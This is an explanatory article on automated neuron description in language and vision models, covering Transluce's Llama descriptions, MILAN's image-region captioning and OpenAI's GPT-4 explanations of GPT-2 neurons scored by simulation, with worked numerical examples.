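# Automated neuron descriptions and interactive interfaces for inspecting language models

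## Neurons, activations and what a description claims

Automated neuron description is a technique in AI interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A language model reads texts on which one neuron, a small unit of another model, is active, and writes a short phrase for what those texts have in common. A third model then tests the phrase by using it to predict the neuron's activity on further text. Researchers used to do all this by hand, and some still do, but models have too many neurons to describe them all that way. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open chat model from Meta, has 458,752. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, October 2024), a report from the research lab Transluce, describes every one of them at a cost of about 4.6 cents each. Transluce also built Monitor, a public interface that uses the descriptions to show what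 is active inside the model while it answers a question.

### Inside one layer of Llama

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. At every token position it holds a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this vector as a communication channel. The vector starts as a representation of the token itself. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its result back, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of that initial representation and the outputs of all the layers so far.

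Llama has 32 layers, each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block moves information from one token position to another, while the MLP block works on one position at a time. The MLP block turns the residual stream vector into a much wider vector (14,336 numbers in Llama), with a nonlinear step on the way. It then projects the wide vector back down and adds the result to the stream. A neuron is one coordinate of the wide vector after the nonlinear step, and its activation is the value of that coordinate at one token of one input. Each neuron has a fixed direction in the residual stream, which the block adds in proportion to the neuron's activation.

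The neuron's position at the nonlinear step matters. Someone could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behavior, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything. The nonlinear step acts on each coordinate separately, so the same kind of rotation there would change the model's behavior. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of coordinates a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for those coordinates. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that carries the choice between verb forms like "is" and "are". They needed about a hundredth as many units when they used neurons instead of the coordinates of the MLP block's output.

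In older designs a neuron computes one weighted sum of its input and passes it through a nonlinear function. Llama's neurons multiply two sums together:

activation = SiLU(w1·z) × (w2·z)

Here z is the vector that the block reads from the residual stream, and w1 and w2 are two lists of the neuron's weights, learned in training. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. SiLU(x) is x times the sigmoid of x. The sigmoid is always between 0 and 1, so SiLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The first factor therefore acts as a gate on the second. Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced this design as SwiGLU, and the Llama, PaLM and Qwen families all adopted it, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

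Some small numbers show where the sign comes from:

| w1·z | SiLU(w1·z) | w2·z | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | 1.76 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 3 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −3 | 0.81 |

SiLU never drops below about −0.28, so a neuron's activation stays close to zero when its gate value is negative, unless its second factor is very large. The sign of a strong activation therefore nearly always matches that of the second factor.

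In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. That rule fits the older, ungated MLP. In Llama it would ignore strongly negative activations, which push the residual stream just as far as strongly positive ones, in the opposite direction. Choi and colleagues therefore wrote a separate description for each sign, or polarity, of every neuron. The two polarities are often related. For example, one neuron has its most negative activations on texts about Portland, Puget Sound and homes for sale in Kent, Washington, and its most positive on texts that mention the eastern Sierra, East Coast breweries and a timestamp in US Eastern time.

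### Several concepts in one neuron

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated kinds of input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the term back to at least a 2016 paper by Nguyen and others. Neuroscientists call the phenomenon mixed selectivity. Choi and colleagues found that "bible" neurons in Llama were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

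The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two concepts share a single number. Concept A adds 1 to it and concept B subtracts 1. A later layer detects A from the positive part and B from the negative part. This works unless both concepts occur together, in which case they cancel to zero and the layer misses both. If each concept occurs independently on 5% of inputs, that happens on only one input in 400, a small loss for fitting two concepts in the space of one. If each occurs half the time, it happens on a quarter of inputs, and the network would do equally well to store one concept and drop the other. Superposition therefore depends on concepts being rare, and most of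 the things people write about are rare in this sense.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They gave a network two dimensions to represent five concepts of unequal importance. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it represented all five, as a pentagon. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so high-dimensional spaces have room for far more concepts. In a space crowded with concepts, a neuron's direction partly overlaps with many concept directions, so the neuron responds a little to each.

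It is less certain that this happens in Llama than the toy models make it seem. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Shi and colleagues also point out that finding a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, even though superposition would produce one. If two concepts each align with their own neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions stay perpendicular, without any crowding.

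If the concepts don't line up with the neurons, researchers can look for directions that do by training a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the model's recorded activations. Its first half computes f = g(W(x − b) + c), where x is the activation vector, W, b and c are learned, and g is usually a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f is much longer than x, eight times as long in the SAEs that Arora and colleagues used for comparison. The second half rebuilds x as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its entry in f. Training pushes the rebuilt vector towards the original while keeping nearly all of f at zero, in the hope that the few nonzero entries on any input each stand for one concept. These entries are called dictionary features. The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, and training the SAE takes extra computation. Choi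 and colleagues chose to describe the plain neurons, though their pipeline would also run on dictionary features.

### A description is a prediction

In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt defines neuron description as "understanding what leads a neuron to be active" and putting that into natural language. Choi and colleagues, including Steinhardt, make this more precise: a neuron is a function that takes in a text and returns a number, and an English description of it is good if a reader who has never seen the neuron could use the description to work out those numbers.

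An example near the top of Choi and colleagues' report is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the subject model, meaning the one under study. The neuron's exemplars, the inputs on which its activation is most extreme, include a request for Python code to compute an upper confidence bound, a list of settings for the Q-learning algorithm, and a passage on off-policy learning for steering a vehicle. All of these concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The explainer, a version of OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini that Choi and colleagues fine-tuned for the job, writes descriptions from exemplars like these. It described this neuron as "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", with "off-policy", "learning" and "confidence rate" as examples. A human expert wrote nearly the same description, with a longer set of examples that ran from efficiency and policy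 to outcome measures.

A simulator then scored both descriptions. The simulator was another copy of Llama, fine-tuned to predict a neuron's activation at each token of a text from the neuron's description. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Transluce's description scored 0.83 and the human's scored 0.74.

A person would take the same idea from either version, so the gap is a bit odd. Perhaps "efficiency" and "outcome measures" made the simulator predict activity on tokens where the neuron is inactive, but Choi and colleagues don't analyse this case. A difference of 0.09 on one showcase neuron is also weak evidence, especially as the simulator was trained on machine-written descriptions and may predict activations better from them.

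This set-up is useful because a description can be shown to be wrong. "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning" implies low activations on recipes and football reports as well as high ones on Q-learning. If the neuron also fires on recipes, or fails to fire on half the Q-learning texts, the predictions are wrong and the score falls, provided that the test contains such texts. Polysemantic neurons are awkward for this reason, since a description can fit one of a neuron's concepts perfectly, score well on exemplars that all come from that concept, and still be wrong about the rest of what the neuron does.

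### Active, contributing, needed

Even a perfect description of this kind only establishes when a neuron is active, not whether the activity affected what the model wrote. Shi and colleagues note in their survey that a network does not necessarily use a feature that someone has described well.

Attribution estimates how much a neuron's activation contributed to a chosen output, such as the model's score for "Austin" as the next token. The simplest version multiplies the activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score would change if the activation increased slightly. A neuron with activation 4 and gradient 0.5 gets an attribution of 2. Another with activation 10 and gradient 0.01 gets only 0.1, even though it is much more active. A neuron with activation −4 and gradient −0.5 also gets an attribution of 2, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

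In ablation, the experimenter replaces a neuron's activation with zero, or with the neuron's average, and runs the model again to see what changes. The change can differ from the attribution, which is an estimate based on the gradient. The gradient is only the slope at the current activation, and later layers are nonlinear. Suppose that a neuron with activation 4 affects the score only through a later unit that outputs 0.5 × activation − 1, or zero if that is negative. The unit outputs 1 and the slope is 0.5, so the attribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output by only 1, from 1 to 0. If the neuron's average is 3, replacing the activation with that average lowers the output by 0.5.

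Integrated gradients, an older attribution method, narrows the gap by averaging the slope over several steps between zero and the actual activation. In this example it gets the loss of 1 exactly right. Arora and colleagues found it noisier and slower in Llama than another method, RelP, which takes a single gradient through a version of the model whose nonlinear parts have been frozen into linear ones. They still checked the selected neurons by ablation in the original model, mostly using averages because zeros can put a network into states it never reaches in normal use.

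Arora and colleagues also found a case in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct where attribution and intervention gave different results. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons with high attribution on this question, picked out 23 whose Transluce descriptions looked meaningful, and sorted them into six groups. They then steered the model by scaling each group's activations up or down, and checked whether its top answer changed. It changed for five of the groups but not for the "state" group, despite that group's high attribution and sensible descriptions.

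A single neuron from the "say a capital" group did much better. It is neuron 8079 in layer 23, on its negative side, and its description is roughly "the word 'is' when the text concerns state capitals". Across 50 questions of this kind, Arora and colleagues scaled its activation to between zero and twice its original value, and in most cases they could make the model name the state instead of the capital. That's a strong result for one neuron out of 458,752. But nobody could have predicted it from the description, which covers when the word "is" appears and not how turning the neuron down affects the answer.

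Choi and colleagues also note in a footnote that neurons with high attribution often have activations well below their extremes, while the descriptions come from the extremes. A description may therefore cover texts unlike the one on which the neuron mattered.

### Where the method comes from

The earliest systems chose descriptions from a fixed list. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, matched units in image networks to a set of visual concepts. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a fixed list can miss things a network has learned that nobody thought to include. MILAN (2022) replaced the list with free-text captions for the image regions that activate a neuron. OpenAI brought the approach to language in 2023, using GPT-4 to write and score explanations for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. FIND supplied test functions with known answers, so that researchers could check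 the accuracy of automated describers. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe how MAIA went beyond a single round of captioning by using a model that proposes inputs, examines the activations and plans new experiments from the results. Sarah Schwettmann worked on MILAN, FIND and MAIA at MIT before she co-wrote the Transluce report, which covered every MLP neuron of a modern chat model.

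## Captioning the images that excite a neuron

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, the captioning system for image networks. The name is short for "mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons". MILAN's captions can be quite specific, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" for one neuron.

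Most of the networks in this work are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. A "neuron" here usually means the output of one filter. It has an activation at every position in the image, so researchers can see which part of the image excited it.

### From image regions to a caption

MILAN starts with the 15 images that activate the neuron most strongly. On each image, it marks the region where the activation is above the neuron's 99th percentile. These marked images are the neuron's exemplars, E.

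Two models then assign probabilities to possible descriptions. A captioning model estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person looking at the marked regions would describe them with the phrase d. Hernandez and colleagues adapted it from a model that captions single images. An image classifier turns each of the 15 images into a list of numbers, drawn mainly from the marked region. The numbers come from several of the classifier's layers, so they cover both fine texture and whole objects. A recurrent network takes the 15 lists and generates one caption for all of them. The second model, which handles only text, estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use d to describe a neuron, regardless of which neuron it is.

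MILAN collects 50 captions that are likely under the captioning model and keeps the one with the highest weighted pointwise mutual information (PMI):

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2

If λ were 1, the score would be ordinary PMI, the logarithm of how many times more likely the phrase becomes after someone sees the regions.

One neuron in the paper fires on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass without animals nearby. Here are some invented probabilities for three captions of it, using natural logarithms:

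| Caption | Probability given the regions | Probability for any neuron | PMI | Weighted PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.69 | −2.44 |
| grass near animals | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 5.30 | −2.07 |
| grass beside the hooves of a grazing cow | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | 6.21 | −4.84 |

An ordinary captioner would choose "animals", the most probable caption given the regions. But people write "animals" about a lot of neurons, and these regions only double its probability. They make "grass near animals" 200 times more likely, and that caption gets the highest weighted score. With λ at 0.2, a caption that is half as likely as another given the regions still scores higher if it is more than 32 times (2^(1/0.2)) rarer in general.

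Ordinary PMI would overcorrect and choose the caption about hooves, mostly because people would so rarely write it. Hernandez and colleagues give a different reason for the weighting, which is that ordinary PMI penalises common words like "the" and so produces captions in bad English.

### Sixty thousand descriptions

Both models needed examples of people describing sets of image regions, but the captions in existing datasets each describe one whole scene. Hernandez and colleagues therefore collected a new dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers who passed a short qualification test looked at a neuron's 15 marked images and summarised in one sentence what the regions showed. They earned eight cents per neuron, which took about 30 seconds. Each neuron received descriptions from three workers.

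The neurons came from seven networks, some trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by object, and some on Places365, which has scenes:

| Design | Task | Neurons, ImageNet version | Neurons, Places365 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | classifying images | 1,152 | 1,376 |
| ResNet152 | classifying images | 3,904 | 3,904 |
| BigGAN | generating images | 3,744 | 4,992 |
| DINO | learning without labels | 1,200 | none |

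DINO is a transformer, and its neurons are in MLP blocks, as Llama's are. The counts add up to 20,272 neurons and just over 60,000 descriptions. Hernandez and colleagues' project page gives 17,000 neurons and nearly 60,000 descriptions, but at three descriptions per neuron, 17,000 neurons would have only 51,000.

The workers often disagreed. For one ResNet152 neuron, the three descriptions were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three may be reasonable summaries of the same pictures, but they suggest quite different ideas of what the neuron does.

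### Agreement with people

To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on all the networks except one, captioned the neurons of the missing network, and compared the captions with the human ones. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are using a language model's word representations. On four classifiers, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38. The same captioner without the p(d) term scored between 0.27 and 0.34, so the mutual-information step helps, though by only 0.01 on one of the four networks. Network Dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25. Compositional Explanations, a tool that joins labels from a fixed list with "and", "or" and "not", scored 0.03 at best. Neither tool learned from the workers' sentences, so scoring them by similarity to those sentences puts them at a disadvantage.

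Further tests varied the gap between training and test networks:

| Trained on neurons from | Tested on neurons from | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| convolutional networks | DINO | 0.34 |
| ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 0.30 |
| Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 0.33 |
| classifiers | BigGAN | 0.34 |
| BigGAN | classifiers | 0.27 |

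When training and test neurons came from the same network, MILAN's scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.52. Changing the training network lowered the score most for BigGAN's neurons, from about 0.5 when MILAN was trained on other BigGAN neurons to 0.34 when it was trained on neurons from classifiers.

These numbers are hard to interpret. Human descriptions of the same neuron agree with each other at only 0.17 to 0.27, so MILAN apparently agrees with people more than they agree with each other, but that doesn't show it describes neurons better than they do. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) found that describing every neuron with the single word "depictions" matched the MILANNOTATIONS descriptions better than any real method did. They suspect that the human descriptions are so noisy that a bland word scores well against all of them,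 and they consider the dataset unreliable as ground truth.

Newer captioners don't score much better either. In *DeVil*, Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) used the same annotations to train two captioners built on pretrained language models. Their average BERTScores were 0.382 and 0.381, against 0.362 for MILAN. If one constant word can outscore a captioner, a difference of 0.02 is not convincing evidence of better captions. Hernandez and colleagues called their agreement tests a sanity check and put more weight on whether the captions are useful.

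### Using the captions

They tried three uses for the captions. The first was to find out which kinds of neurons matter to a ResNet18 image classifier trained on ImageNet. They captioned its neurons, ranked them by a property of the caption, such as its number of adjectives, and ablated them in that order, 2% at a time. Accuracy fell faster when they started with neurons whose captions had many adjectives or prepositions than when they ablated neurons at random. It fell more slowly when they started with neurons whose captions joined very different things, like animals and vehicles.

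This result isn't clear evidence about meaning, because the experiment doesn't separate what a neuron responds to from which layer it is in. Neurons with adjectives in their captions are most common in the early layers, and neurons whose captions contain dissimilar words are more common in the late ones. Damage to an early layer may spread through every layer after it.

The second use was to audit whether networks trained on pictures with blurred faces still develop face detectors. Some researchers blur every face in a training set to protect privacy. Hernandez and colleagues took 12 network designs, each trained once on ordinary ImageNet and once on a version with blurred faces. They searched the captions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", then checked the matching neurons by hand. The ordinary networks had 213 neurons selective for human faces, and those trained on blurred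 faces had 142. Several of those 142 neurons seemed to respond mostly to women's faces or to Asian faces.

Because people checked each neuron, false matches are not much of a worry. But the search would miss a face neuron captioned "similar color patterns", so the counts are better read as minimums. Even so, finding any real face neurons in the networks trained on blurred faces is enough to show that blurring did not prevent them from forming.

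The third use, repairing a classifier, gives the best evidence that the captions are informative. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on ten classes of photographs, with the correct class name printed in the corner of half the training images. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test photographs with a random class name in the corner, compared with 69.9% on images without the misleading text.

MILAN's captions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons. The experimenters removed each of the 300 on its own to measure how much ordinary accuracy depended on it, then deleted them cumulatively, starting with the least important. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the misleading images had risen by 4.9 percentage points, slightly less than half the gap. Applying the same procedure to all neurons, regardless of caption, raised it by less than one point.

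The number 13 came from watching accuracy on the misleading test images, which someone repairing a real classifier wouldn't have. A stopping rule based only on ordinary images would have removed 8 neurons and gained 3.1 points. That gain is modest, but the comparison with uncaptioned neurons makes it fairly convincing.

### Where MILAN breaks

MILAN writes good captions only for things its annotators described. It gave the caption "noodle dishes" to a neuron whose images included brass instruments, and "similar color patterns" to one that people described as "sea life". For a neuron active on crowds, it wrote "athletes", describing the surroundings instead of the marked region. Its captions are also shorter and less varied than the human ones. In the transfer tests, they averaged 2.7 words and used about 1,000 different words, while the annotators' captions averaged 4.5 words and used about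 4,600.

It also uses only 15 images per neuron, all from among those that activate the neuron most strongly. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) point out in *CoSy* that human evaluation usually has the same problem, because people describe the top images. A caption's agreement with their descriptions therefore measures how well it fits those images, not how well it describes the neuron.

The more basic problem is that MILAN never tests a caption. Suppose the grass neuron also fires on grass beside fences, but the image collection has few fences. MILAN would still choose "grass near animals". The p(d) term favours specific captions, but it measures how rarely people use a phrase, and nothing in the formula depends on how the neuron responds to other images. An experimenter could test the caption by showing the network pictures of grass with animals, with fences and with neither. MAIA, the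 later agent from MIT, runs experiments of this kind.

### Testing captions with generated images

Image generators made it easier to test a neuron's description on new pictures. Describe-and-Dissect, by Bai and colleagues, uses an off-the-shelf model to caption each of a neuron's top images and GPT-3.5 to condense the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then draws ten pictures for each candidate, and the final choice depends partly on how strongly those pictures activate the neuron. Crowd workers rated the descriptions for ResNet-50 at 4.15 out of 5 on average, against 3.21 for MILAN. They picked Describe-and-Dissect as the best of four methods 51% of the time, against 13% for MILAN. However, the workers judged how well descriptions fit the top images, and Bai and colleagues concede that choosing those images differently would probably have suited MILAN better.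 The test with generated pictures also added little. In a smaller study, it raised the average rating from 3.84 to 3.97.

Kopf and colleagues use generated pictures to evaluate descriptions from any method. Their score, AUC, is the probability that a picture generated from the description activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen ordinary photograph, so a meaningless description would score 0.5. MILAN averaged between 0.44 and 0.65 on six networks. Oikarinen and Weng's *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which matches neurons to words with a model that compares images and text, averaged between 0.78 and 0.95. MILAN's low scores may come partly from the test, since captions like "white areas" are hard to turn into pictures, but MILAN also produced the caption "nothing", which would not help a human reader either.

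*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses the test to search for a description. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws it, and the neuron's average activation on the pictures is the concept's score. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose another concept, for ten rounds. LINE reached an average AUC of 0.95, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. A software bug on two of the six networks lowered Describe-and-Dissect's average. The comparison did not include MILAN.

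LINE and the CoSy test used the same image generator, which could have inflated LINE's scores, so Zaigrajew and colleagues also ran a check on ordinary photographs. They correlated each neuron's activation with how well the photograph matched the neuron's label, as judged by an image–text model. LINE came first overall, but its average correlation was only 0.047, against 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect. Errors by the image–text model may partly explain these low correlations. Still, pictures that match a label can excite a neuron almost every time even if the label predicts very little about the neuron's activity on other pictures.

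## Explaining text neurons and scoring them by simulation

MILAN chose its captions without testing them on new images. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) made testing part of the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator.

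### Showing GPT-4 the activations

The first step is to collect exemplars. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. (Atkinson and Feucht instead report 50,000 excerpts and the top 20.) Exemplars like these led to better explanations than random text did.

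The prompt lists each excerpt one token per line, with each token followed by a tab and its activation. The activations are rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, with negative values set to 0. Dropping the negative values loses little information in GPT-2, because its neurons have no gate and their activations never go below about −0.17, so one description per neuron is enough. A few solved examples show GPT-4 what an explanation should look like.

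Lee and colleagues reran this step and tried other ways of laying out the same evidence. The project page for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* shows some of the results, with average human ratings out of 5. For neuron 541 in layer 5, GPT-4 wrote "words ending in 'amy'" (4.2). Neuron 674 in layer 42 was harder to explain. With OpenAI's layout, GPT-4 wrote "phrases implying successful achievement or performance" (4.6), but with other layouts it wrote "verbs followed by adverbs or prepositions" (3.6) and "conversational phrases or idioms commonly used in spoken English" (2.6). All three sound plausible, so reading them is not enough to choose between them.

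### Predicting activations from the explanation

In the second step, the simulator gets the explanation and a text, but not the neuron's real activations. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token as a number from 0 to 10. The simplest way is to ask about one token at a time, which takes 64 prompts for a 64-token excerpt. A faster version uses a single "all at once" prompt for the whole excerpt.

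It works because a language model computes probabilities for the next token at every position in a prompt, even when the prompt already contains that token. The prompt lists the whole text with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. For each "unknown", the scoring program takes the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the numbers 0 to 10 at that position, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes the expected value. In the solved examples, the activations switch from "unknown" to real numbers partway through, so a number is always a plausible next token.

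Suppose that for one token GPT-4 gives a probability of 0.2 to "unknown", 0.1 to "0", 0.2 to "7", 0.4 to "8" and 0.1 to "9". Without "unknown", the probabilities add up to 0.8, so the program divides each of them by 0.8:

expected value = 0.125 × 0 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.125 × 9 = 6.875

The most likely number alone would be 8. The expected value is lower because GPT-4 thought the neuron might be silent on this token.

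This trick requires access to the model's probabilities. OpenAI's public interface did not provide them for GPT-4 when Lee and colleagues ran their tests, so they used a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, as the simulator.

The third step computes the simulation score, which is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations over all tokens of all the scoring excerpts together:

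score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

Here sᵢ is the predicted activation at token i, aᵢ is the real one, and s̄ and ā are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

Take an invented neuron that responds strongly to Canadian cities and weakly to other cities, and compare two descriptions of it on a six-token text:

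| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "Canadian cities" | Predicted from "travel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| flew | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| from | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Toronto | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| to | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The real activations average 1. For "Canadian cities", the predictions average 1.5, the numerator is 27, and the score is 27 / √(67.5 × 14) = 0.88. For "travel", the predictions average 3, the numerator is 12, and the score is 12 / √(34 × 14) = 0.55. Missing "Paris" lowers the first description's score a little. Predicting 9 where the activation is 4 doesn't lower it, because correlation ignores scale. This is useful here because the simulator's predictions, from 0 to 10, aren't in the neuron's own units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) applied two sanity checks to 18 metrics for judging explanations, and Pearson correlation was one of five that passed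 both.

### Choosing the texts to score on

The score of 0.55 for "travel" is somewhat too high because the test had only one sentence, which was about cities. Suppose the test also included "He flew home late last night", on which the neuron does not activate. Given "Canadian cities", the simulator predicts zero for all six new tokens, and the explanation scores 0.89 over the twelve tokens. If the simulator predicts 6 for "flew" and 3 for "home" when given "travel", that explanation's score drops to 0.47.

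Bills and colleagues therefore scored explanations on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, which they called top-and-random scoring. They also tried random excerpts alone, which are closer to the model's normal input. But most neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain hardly any activity. If all the activations are zero, the correlation is undefined.

Top-and-random scoring avoids this problem but penalizes explanations of polysemantic neurons less, because a neuron's top excerpts may all come from one concept. Atkinson and Feucht say this was partly deliberate. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation, and they still wanted to find out how well the method would work if someone solved polysemanticity.

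### Putting simulated activations into the model

Correlation treats every token alike, although an error in a simulated activation may affect GPT-2's output a lot on one token and hardly at all on another. Bills and colleagues also used a more direct check, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 runs. If the explanation captures what matters about the neuron, GPT-2's predictions should barely change.

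For comparison, they also replaced the neuron with its average activation, which removes all information about the text. The score is

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the average activation)

The "change" is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between GPT-2's next-token probabilities before and after the replacement, averaged over token positions and texts. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the average activation causes a change of 0.010 and the simulated activations cause 0.004, the score is 0.6. A perfect simulation scores 1, and a simulation that causes a larger change than the average activation gets a negative score.

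Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute because GPT-2 has to run again with each set of replaced activations. Bills and colleagues found that correlation scores tracked ablation scores reasonably well, and they mostly used correlation. A perfect ablation score wouldn't mean that the explanation tells a reader what the neuron does to the output, because GPT-2's own weights turn the simulated activations into that effect.

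### Mostly low scores

Most of the explanations were poor. Choi and colleagues cite a mean score of 0.151, a correlation at which the predictions account for only about 2% of the variance in the activations (0.151 squared). A typical explanation therefore did much worse than "travel" in the example above. OpenAI counted just over 1,000 neurons that scored at least 0.8, or about one in 300.

Scores fell with depth, and Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-explained neurons were mostly in the early layers. Some neurons there are easy to describe because they respond to a single word or part of a word, like the "amy" neuron. OpenAI conceded that most of its well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". Dan Mossing, a co-author, found less trivial ones, including neurons for similes, using a table that predicts each activation from the token alone for comparison. If the table can't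 predict a neuron's activations, the neuron must depend on context.

Larger subject models had much lower scores, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. This was a serious problem because OpenAI hoped to use the method on its largest models to detect things like dishonesty.

For some neurons, OpenAI's contractors also wrote explanations, which were still better on average than GPT-4's. When contractors judged explanations, they preferred the ones with higher scores. This is some reassurance that high-scoring explanations didn't contain information for the simulator in a form that people can't read.

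OpenAI found several ways to raise the scores. Stronger explainers helped, though the gains came slowly. Revision also helped. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own explanation, then rewrote it after seeing the neuron's activations on them. This suits explanations that are too broad, a fault Leo Gao noticed during the project. If the first explanation of the invented neuron were "city names", GPT-4 could try a sentence about Cairo and Tokyo, see weak activations, and narrow the explanation to "Canadian cities". Changing the subject model's activation function also raised scores, but it requires training a new model, so it can't help explain an existing one.

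The largest gain came from explaining directions in the space of a layer's activations instead of individual neurons. Bills and colleagues started with random directions, explained each one, adjusted it so that its activations better matched the simulator's predictions, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the directions they found had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the neurons. A high average is not surprising, because the procedure optimises the score itself. But the same explainer and simulator did well on these directions, so the low scores for neurons in the same layer were not entirely due to GPT-4's limitations.

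Lee and colleagues' reruns suggest that the numbers also depend a lot on the models doing the explaining and simulating. For these tests they drew neurons from those that scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. They compared OpenAI's prompt with a shorter one, which shows the plain excerpt followed by a list of its most active tokens:

| Explainer | Prompt | Mean simulation score | Mean human rating out of 5 |
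|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI's | 0.242 | 3.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | shorter | 0.293 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI's | 0.228 | 4.37 |
| GPT-4 | shorter | 0.225 | 4.40 |

The shorter prompt used 959 tokens on average instead of 2,338. It clearly helped GPT-3.5 but made no real difference to GPT-4. Oddly, GPT-4's explanations scored lower than GPT-3.5's on these neurons, although OpenAI had found that stronger explainers get higher scores. The two models explained different samples of neurons, which may partly explain this, and the weaker simulator may also have made less use of GPT-4's explanations.

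All four averages are well below 0.35, even though every neuron had previously scored above that. Some drop is normal when researchers select neurons for high scores and measure them again, because part of each high score was luck. OpenAI's published explanations had also been through extra refinement. But the human judges, five of the co-authors, gave GPT-4's explanations about 4.4 out of 5. They looked at activations in OpenAI's online neuron viewer, so their ratings, like the agreement tests for MILAN, measure how well an explanation fits the examples shown.

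### Neuron puzzles

A low score on a real neuron has at least two possible causes. GPT-4 may have missed the pattern, or the neuron may have no pattern that fits in a short phrase. To distinguish between these causes, Bills and colleagues invented neurons whose explanations were already known, which they called neuron puzzles.

Each puzzle consists of a few sentences, an activation for every token, the true explanation and several false ones. The activations are written by hand to fit the true explanation, so there is no need to run GPT-2. A hypothetical puzzle might have high activations on a word only when it appears for the second time in a sentence. An explainer that just listed the active words would be wrong, and the explainer would be at fault because a correct explanation exists. The false explanations can also be used to test the simulator, since the true explanation should get the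 highest score.

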